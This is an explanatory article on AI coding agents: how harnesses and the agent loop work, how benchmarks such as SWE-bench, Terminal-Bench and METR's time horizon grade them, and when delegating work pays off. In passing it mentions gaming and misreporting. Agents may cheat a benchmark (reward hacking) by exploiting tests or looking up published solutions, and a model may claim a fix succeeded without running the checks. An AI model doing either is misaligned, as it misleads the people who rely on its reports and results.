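# AI coding agents: measuring whether they can complete software tasks, and finding out why they fail

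## Coding agents, harnesses and the benchmarks that test them

A coding agent is a language model that runs inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A person gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and minutes or hours later it returns a changed codebase. Until 2025 most AI tools for programmers either completed the line under the cursor or answered questions in a chat window. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that spring.

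Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* reports that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, developers found that Claude Code could build production software fairly reliably with limited supervision. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on assignments of the kind a software company gives its staff, and the two best completed fewer than 8% of them. The two findings concern different tasks and different standards of success, so they need not conflict. Weighing them requires some knowledge of what a coding agent consists of and how benchmark makers decide that a task is done.

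### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file. The harness is the software around the model: its tools, instructions, memory handling, retry rules and stopping rules. Some authors call it a "scaffold". Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term in much the same way, for the layer that provides the tools and manages what text the model receives. A coding agent is the model and the harness together. For example, the model GPT-6 Astra running in Codex is one agent, and the same model in another harness is a different agent that may well score differently.

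*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model interact. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command to run. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

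OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a bug report from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as an example of a well-specified task. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns a string into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

An agent might attempt the fix as follows. The model's first reply requests a run of the user's example. The harness runs it and returns the crash message, which points to a file and a line. The second reply requests the text of that file, where the function sets `kern` only under a certain condition but a later line always uses it. The third reply is an edit that moves the later line under the condition, and the harness writes it to disk. The fourth requests a rerun of the example along with SymPy's existing tests for that part of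 the library, and everything passes. The fifth states that the bug is gone and contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

In this ordinary case, the model's own output ends the work, but a harness can also impose limits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes two, a cap on tool-using turns and a cap on spending. Neither applies unless the developer sets it. The repair in Anthropic's example takes three tool-using turns, so a cap of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. The basic loop doesn't check whether the closing message is true. If the model had skipped the fourth step and still reported success, the harness would have stopped just the same.

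Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, but each model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so an agent can later break a rule that it followed at first.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of a run, including the model's messages, its actions and the results of those actions. Claude Code saves the trajectory to a file as it works. Because a model samples its output with some randomness, two runs of the same agent on the same task can involve different actions, and one may succeed where the other fails.

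### How SWE-bench turns an old bug into a task

A task benchmark is a fixed set of assignments with a fixed way of grading them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later coding benchmarks follow or react against. It draws on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. On GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an "issue", and a developer proposes code changes in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers may merge.

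Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. They then ran those tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

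The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the pull request or the tests that will grade its work, which are called hidden tests. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding which lines to change.

Two kinds of hidden test grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. For the SymPy bug, the fail-to-pass test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. An edit that suppressed the crash and returned nothing would fail it. An edit that fixed this case but broke the function for other inputs should fail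 a pass-to-pass test, if the project has one for those inputs. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behaviour.

A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves. There is no partial credit, so an agent that passes nine of ten fail-to-pass tests gets the same zero as one that changed nothing. The agent does not have to reproduce the human solution, and the code's readability and fit with the project's style do not affect the grade.

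Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best result in 2023, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search selected files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a single edit rather than working in a loop. It could not open other files or run anything. At one of the prompt lengths that Jimenez and colleagues examined, for almost half of the tasks, the search missed every file that needed editing. When they supplied the right files, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8%, so poor search explains just part of the early failure. In 2024, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, the early coding agent Devin raised the record to 13.86%.

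Some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible because the issue was too vague or the tests demanded something the issue never mentioned. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. OpenAI selected 500 of the tasks that were left to form SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of this subset with the best harness tried. Gradient Institute reports that the strongest models resolved roughly 95% by mid-2026. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the subset as a measure of leading models (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

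Even taken at face value, that 95% covers mostly small tasks. The developers who screened the 500 tasks estimated that an engineer would need less than fifteen minutes to fix 196 of them and more than an hour to fix only 45.

### Terminal tasks, longer tasks and assignments in many parts

Terminal-Bench, which appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, widened testing beyond code edits. It gives an agent a command line on an isolated machine and a goal, such as configuring a network or analysing a dataset. Each task has its own machine image, a human-verified solution, and tests that check what the agent leaves behind. In later versions, that may be a database, a compiled program or a trained model as well as source code.

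Terminal-Bench's maintainers have had to keep replacing its tasks. *Terminal-Bench*, the paper on version 2.0, reported that the leading agents scored below 65% on 89 tasks. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5, running in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on the lightly revised version 2.1. That month the maintainers released version 3.0 with 74 harder tasks, on which Terminal-Bench lists the same agent at 33.8%. In August, version 4.0 dropped eight of those tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. It also repaired 19 others and set a uniform limit of eight hours per run. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists a best score of 67.2%, by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The repairs and longer time limits may explain part of the rise, but most of it more likely comes from newer models.

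Other benchmarks stayed with coding but set larger tasks. DeepSWE consists of 113 problems that people wrote for the benchmark, so models cannot have memorised an existing fix. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE's solutions are around 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the original SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that allows up to 20 hours for each task. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for large codebases. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The grader awards partial credit, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3%. Yet on 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores are a poor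 guide to how often an agent would succeed on everyday requests.

The most recent benchmarks chain many requests together. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent works on one codebase through 5 to 15 steps, each starting from the code it wrote in the previous steps. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build 17 web products over 241 feature requests and grades only the finished products, which a second agent tries out in a browser. In Xuan's benchmark, the agent starts with a brief handoff note and must gather the remaining requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues.

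These benchmarks usually count an assignment as complete only if every part of it works. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right gets all ten right only 35% of the time. This scoring rule is one reason the two leading models in Xuan's test passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

### The Coding Agent Index

Because so many tests are in use, buyers and journalists often look for a single number. The one they see most often may be the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of the laboratories that make them. Version 2.1, current since November 2026, combines 322 tasks from three benchmarks, according to the company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

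| Component | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of a real open-source project | 0 if any blocking check fails, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Reaches a goal at the command line | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a codebase works | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

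FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The blocking checks cover problems that would make these developers reject a change. A change that clears these checks earns between 70% and 100%, so a FrontierCode score is not a resolve rate. Cognition's best result, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, means that between 45.5% and 65% of the model's attempts cleared every blocking check.

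The agent attempts each task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the three results, then averages across the tasks in each benchmark, and gives the three benchmarks equal weight. Because Terminal-Bench has the fewest tasks, each one affects the index more, by about half a point compared with about a quarter of a point for a FrontierCode task. Averaging also hides how consistent an agent is. On the pass-or-fail components, an agent that passes every task on one attempt in three scores 33%, and so does an agent that passes the same third of the tasks every time, even though only the second is reliable on any task.

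An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, exceeds the time limit or stops because the model or its provider refuses the task on safety grounds, which can happen with the security tasks in the set. Some harnesses respond to a refusal by switching to another model, and the attempt is then scored as usual. On the FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench tasks, Artificial Analysis also gives zero for cheating, which the literature often calls reward hacking. This means raising the score by exploiting the test or breaking the task's rules, for example by looking up the published solution.

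Each row of the public table represents an agent with particular settings, so one model can appear several times. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* advises reading the index alongside the separate scores, because agents with similar totals can have different strengths. Comparisons over time need even more care, because the index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Its code-writing component changed from a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to DeepSWE, then FrontierCode 1.1, then FrontierCode 2.0. In Cognition's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a nine-point drop due entirely to the harder test.

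## What it would mean to cross a practical threshold

The belief that coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025 rests mainly on programmers' accounts of their own work. On 4 January, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about each new model, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that had tipped "across an invisible capability line" and could now solve much harder coding problems. In the May talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison said that agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work", so a developer could use them daily without spending most of the time fixing their mistakes. Willison credited both the models and the harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models on tasks with automatically checkable results, especially for use in Codex and Claude Code.

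Others agree that the change happened, and roughly when. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, attributes the change mainly to Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Some of the suddenness may come from the Christmas break, which *November Inflection* notes gave busy people two weeks to try the new models. Many used them as agents on personal projects. The writer Paul Ford finished side projects that had sat untouched for a decade, and Chris Ashworth, who runs a theatre software company, built a lighting application for three users. Willison later retired quite a few of his holiday projects. These people could judge whether an agent had saved them effort, but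 a bug in a hobby project does little harm. Their accounts are good evidence about such projects and weaker evidence about software that a company has to maintain for years.

### Five meanings of "threshold"

Whether agents have crossed a practical threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. The simplest definition is a benchmark score, such as resolving 80% of SWE-bench Verified. Any such figure is arbitrary, because the score doesn't measure how serious a failure would be. Equal gains in score also may not reflect equal gains in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that if many of a benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult, a small improvement in ability can raise the score a lot. Whether a new model looks like a jump can also depend on the benchmark. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, less than a point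 above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led by 58.1% to 42.8%.

A success rate at a given task length is more informative. For example, if an agent finishes half of the tasks that take a person four hours, its time horizon at 50% success is four hours. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

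Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs a practical threshold, the level of performance at which handing over a specified kind of task becomes worthwhile, given a specified amount of time and money. Willison's "mostly-work" is closest to this meaning because it concerns the time a developer spends on repairs. The same agent can meet this threshold for one person but not for another who needs longer to check the results.

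A company can also define a threshold as a role. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had predicted the company would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached this goal. It defines an intern as a system that completes "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

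Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. The definition also doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much direction the system may need, so a system could meet it and still take up more of its supervisor's time than it saved. OpenAI acknowledged that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention. The company also reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human workday, but *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this figure doesn't measure research output.

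A safety framework sets levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework, and it moved the model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, though about 85% of the computing power they lost went to other models. A false alarm delays some research, while failing to detect a real danger could leave a model that can break into real systems with weak defences around it.

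When the question is whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its ability is the worse mistake. If failing to restrict a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, it is better to restrict the model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. For someone delegating ordinary work, overestimating the agent is often the worse mistake. The same uncertain evidence can therefore justify both treating a model as dangerous and not relying on it for routine programming.

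### When delegation pays

The practical threshold can be calculated. Suppose a person needs *H* hours to do a task by hand. Delegating it to an agent takes *s* hours to specify the task and *r* hours to review the result, plus provider's fees equivalent to *a* hours of working time. The agent succeeds with probability *p*.

Assume for now that review catches every failure and that the person then does the whole task by hand. The overhead *s* + *r* + *a* arises every time, while the *H* hours of manual work arise only when the agent fails, with probability 1 − *p*. Delegation saves time on average if

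*s* + *r* + *a* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*.

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*H* from both sides leaves *s* + *r* + *a* < *pH*, so the condition is

*p* > (*s* + *r* + *a*) / *H*.

A four-hour task might need half an hour to specify, 45 minutes to review, and running costs equivalent to nine minutes of work. The overhead is then 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 1.4 hours, and the threshold success rate is 1.4/4, or 35%. Under these assumptions, an agent can be worth using even if it fails more than half the time.

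*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same rule to a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which puts the threshold at about 27%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human expert's in 12.5% of comparisons, and using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. At 29.1%, o4-mini roughly broke even at 1.02 times, and GPT-5, at 39.0%, reached 1.12 times. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts, but review and rework used up nearly all of that advantage.

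This calculation undervalues the models' work by assuming the expert redoes anything that loses the comparison. When other experts examined GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged them "acceptable but subpar". But the calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which makes the models look more useful than they are. The experts put roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures in that category.

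One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* considers a later case in which a model matched or beat experts 72% of the time on tasks that took them seven hours, and an expert needed an hour to check each result. It estimates an average saving of three hours. By the rule above, the saving is *pH* minus the overhead, or about five hours minus the overhead, so a three-hour saving implies two hours of overhead. Checking takes one of those hours, and writing the request and waiting would have to take the other. Clearer instructions can therefore increase the saving by raising the success rate and shortening the review.

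Longer tasks can be worth delegating to an agent at lower success rates if the overhead grows more slowly than the task's length. If 1.4 hours of overhead were enough for an eight-hour task, the threshold success rate would drop to 17.5%. In practice, agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the results usually take longer to review.

### Failures that get past review

Review doesn't catch everything. Suppose that in the four-hour example a fifth of the agent's failures slip through, and that each one costs 20 hours of repairs and disruption later. The other four fifths still cost four hours of manual work. The average cost of a failure rises from 4 hours to

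0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 hours.

Delegation is now worthwhile if 1.4 + 7.2(1 − *p*) < 4. The failure rate 1 − *p* must be below 2.6/7.2, or 36%, so the agent must succeed about 64% of the time. The threshold has almost doubled, although neither the agent nor the length of the task has changed. A developer working on a hobby project and another on a payment system could therefore disagree about whether the same agent is worth using, and both be right.

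The developer's threshold can also differ from the employer's. If someone else has to deal with the hidden failures, a failure takes up only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 hours of the developer's time on average, and delegation saves the developer time at any success rate above 19%. At success rates between 19% and 64%, the developer gains but the employer loses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, perfectly rational workers can delegate more and check less than the employer would want, even when access to AI raises the basic success rate.

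Some organisations set a maximum error rate instead of weighing errors against savings. They then need evidence that the agent meets it, and they may not have enough until long after the agent is good enough for the job. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested such a policy on 1,676 difficult questions. The system released an AI answer only if an automatic verifier gave it a high enough confidence score. With a required score of 0.90 and up to two rounds of answering, the AI handled 63% of the questions, but 14% of its released answers were wrong. Requiring a score of 1.00 and allowing up to ten rounds cut the error rate to about 1.5%. But when the maximum error rate was 5%, the approval procedure still rejected every policy in all 30 repetitions, even in repetitions with 800 expert evaluations.

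### Why steady progress can feel sudden

People near a break-even point can change their habits abruptly. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker chooses how much work to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check the results. For any fixed amount of checking, the benefit changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is almost always zero or everything. A tiny improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can therefore move the worker from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it.

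The four-hour task behaves the same way. If nobody reviews the agent's work, the overhead falls to 0.65 hours, but every failure now costs 20 hours. The average cost in hours is then:

| Agent's success rate | By hand | Agent with review | Agent without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 98% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Reviewed delegation starts to take less time than manual work when the agent's success rate reaches 64%, and unreviewed delegation becomes the fastest option at about 94%. The time saved doesn't jump at either point. At 65%, reviewed delegation saves only about five minutes per task. A sudden change in how developers work is therefore weak evidence that agents' abilities have suddenly changed.

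The success rate can also rise steeply while the underlying ability improves slowly. If a task has twenty steps, and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, all twenty succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Raising the success rate of each step by four percentage points takes the agent from well below the 64% threshold to well above it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formula for the number of steps an agent can complete with a given probability. For a 50% probability, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. That gives about 14 steps at a 95% success rate, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Gains that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

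### Agents can make errors and recover

The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that any error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues call both assumptions simplifications, and their own experiment contradicts the first. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best performer in that test, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, except for those that reasoned before answering.

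Coding agents often recover from errors, so it is wrong to assume that any error is fatal. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 610 succeeded. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If every error had been fatal, the success rate would have been about 10% instead of 34%. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may make fewer errors or recover from more of them.

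The result of the twenty-step example changes if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose that an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of those errors. Only 1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, so the agent completes the twenty-step task 82% of the time. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and never recovers does equally well. Better recovery could therefore have produced much of the change that Willison noticed, even if the models made as many errors as before. A harness could help with recovery, for example by running the tests and returning the error messages to the model.

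Recovering from a mistake is much harder when nothing signals that it has happened. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer applications, and restarted them in the middle of their own failed runs. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start, but the strongest agents rescued only 22% to 24% of the failed runs. This figure understates how often agents recover from errors in general, because it covers only runs that had already failed once. But it suggests that the example's repair rate of four in five would be far too optimistic for mistakes that agents don't notice at first.

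Differences between tasks also make it hard to tell how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of work that a task would take a person. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the data behind that analysis cannot show whether the risk falls within each task. If the risk is constant within every task but higher for some tasks than for others, the agent fails the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall. Running the same agent on the same task several times can help distinguish these explanations.

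### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how far a user can depend on an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its runs and attempts each task three times. If every task has the same 70% chance and the runs are independent, at least one of the three succeeds on 97% of tasks (1 − 0.3³), while all three succeed on only 34% (0.7³). If the agent instead always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 70%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k and the chance of success in all *k* attempts pass^k. If a report gives only one of these figures, the same agent can look excellent or unreliable depending on which one it is.

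Real agents fall between these two cases. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in which 83% of the sets of runs were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about luck on a particular attempt.

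At-least-once success is the relevant measure if a quick check can pick out the good attempts. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had a coding agent run around 120 experiments to speed up Liquid, the company's template engine. A suite of 974 tests could expose changes that broke something, and a timing script showed which changes reduced the running time. Many experiments could fail without doing harm, and the final version ran 53% faster. Every-time success matters when an agent does a recurring job unattended, such as updating a program's dependencies each night, because the results of a single bad run may reach users.

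When a person has to review each attempt, a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success is high enough. In the original four-hour example, where review catches every failure, the specification already exists after the first attempt. A second attempt therefore takes only 0.9 hours and saves time on average if its chance of success exceeds 22.5%. But a failure is evidence that the task is hard for the agent. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half have 25%. The first attempt succeeds 60% of the time, but after one failure the chance on the next attempt is only 29%. That is still above 22.5%, but by much less than the 60% average would be. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that repeated attempts would increase GPT-5's speed advantage from 1.12 to 1.39 times, but they gave every retry the same chance of success as the first attempt. They also left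 out the improvements that people make to their instructions after seeing a failure, which would raise the agent's chance of success.

Agents can handle only shorter tasks when they must succeed every time. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data, in which the tasks that agents had a 50% chance of completing four times out of four were 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those they had a 50% chance of completing once.

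## Task length as a measure of ability: the time horizon

If agents fail mainly because some tasks are beyond them, rather than because of bad luck, users would want to know in advance which tasks those are. METR predicts this from how long a skilled person needs for the task. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear and proposed describing AI systems' abilities in human terms. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long people need for tasks that an agent is expected to complete at a given rate, usually 50%.

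METR's chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known graphs in AI. The method behind it supports a much narrower claim than the prediction that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026) notes that people often share the chart to suggest this.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

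The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

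A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

METR then runs the agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and marks each run as a pass or a failure. It chooses the harness beforehand, using a separate and smaller set of tasks. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The formula is

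ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so a *p* of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, the odds are even and *p* is 50%. Every doubling of the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by *b*.

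METR picks the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks. Each task in a family of 16, for example, counts a quarter as much as a standalone task. To see how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data and fits the curve to each sample. The spread of the results gives the 95% interval METR publishes with each horizon.

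### A worked case

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. (METR's formula uses the natural logarithm of task length, so the same slope would be about 0.87.) A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the right side of the formula is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds of success are then e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer than four hours, so the chance falls to 23%.

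| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Odds of 4 to 1 have a logarithm of 1.386, and 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours. That gives 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. For any success rate *q*, the horizon is

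*h* / 2^(ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / *b*).

The slope matters as much here as the four-hour horizon. An agent with the same horizon but a slope of 1.0 would have an 80% horizon of 92 minutes, almost twice as long as this agent's.

The formula also gives the horizon an agent needs for delegation to save time. In the four-hour example from the previous section, handing over the task saved time if the agent's success rate was at least 35% and review caught every failure, or at least 64% if a fifth of the failures slipped through. An agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed 50% of the time, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. With a slope of 0.6, it would need a horizon of nearly eight hours to reach 64% on that task, and about 96 hours to reach the 94% at which skipping review became the fastest option. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon as more useful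 for deciding how much work to hand over without review, but in this example even an 80% success rate would be much too low for that.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, as they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

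A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's daily work. METR times people who start each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A company's own developers, who already know the codebase, would often need less time than METR records. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can grade. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

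Even on METR's own tasks, a 50% chance of success can be an average of very different chances on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Someone who knew which third a task belonged to could predict the result far better than someone who knew only the horizon.

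Many users would like to know the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. In the worked case it would be about 71 seconds, so METR would need many very short tasks, and reliable human times are harder to get for those. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time also takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Repeated runs of a few tasks wouldn't be independent, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. And if one task in a hundred were broken, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

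One could read the 99% horizon off the fitted curve, but the answer would depend more on the curve's assumed shape than on the data. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. That would help with forecasting, but a user who wants to run an agent unattended would still need to measure its reliability on that particular job.

### The record from 2025 to November 2026

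METR's 2025 paper covered models released since 2019 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. With the new set, the doubling time came out at 131 days instead of 165 for models released since 2023, and 89 days instead of 109 for models released since 2024.

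Most of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also switched evaluation software, but this explained little of the difference. The first five rows below show the January estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

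| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

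By then, the agents were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When Metavert consulted the page on 6 October, its update log had no later entry.

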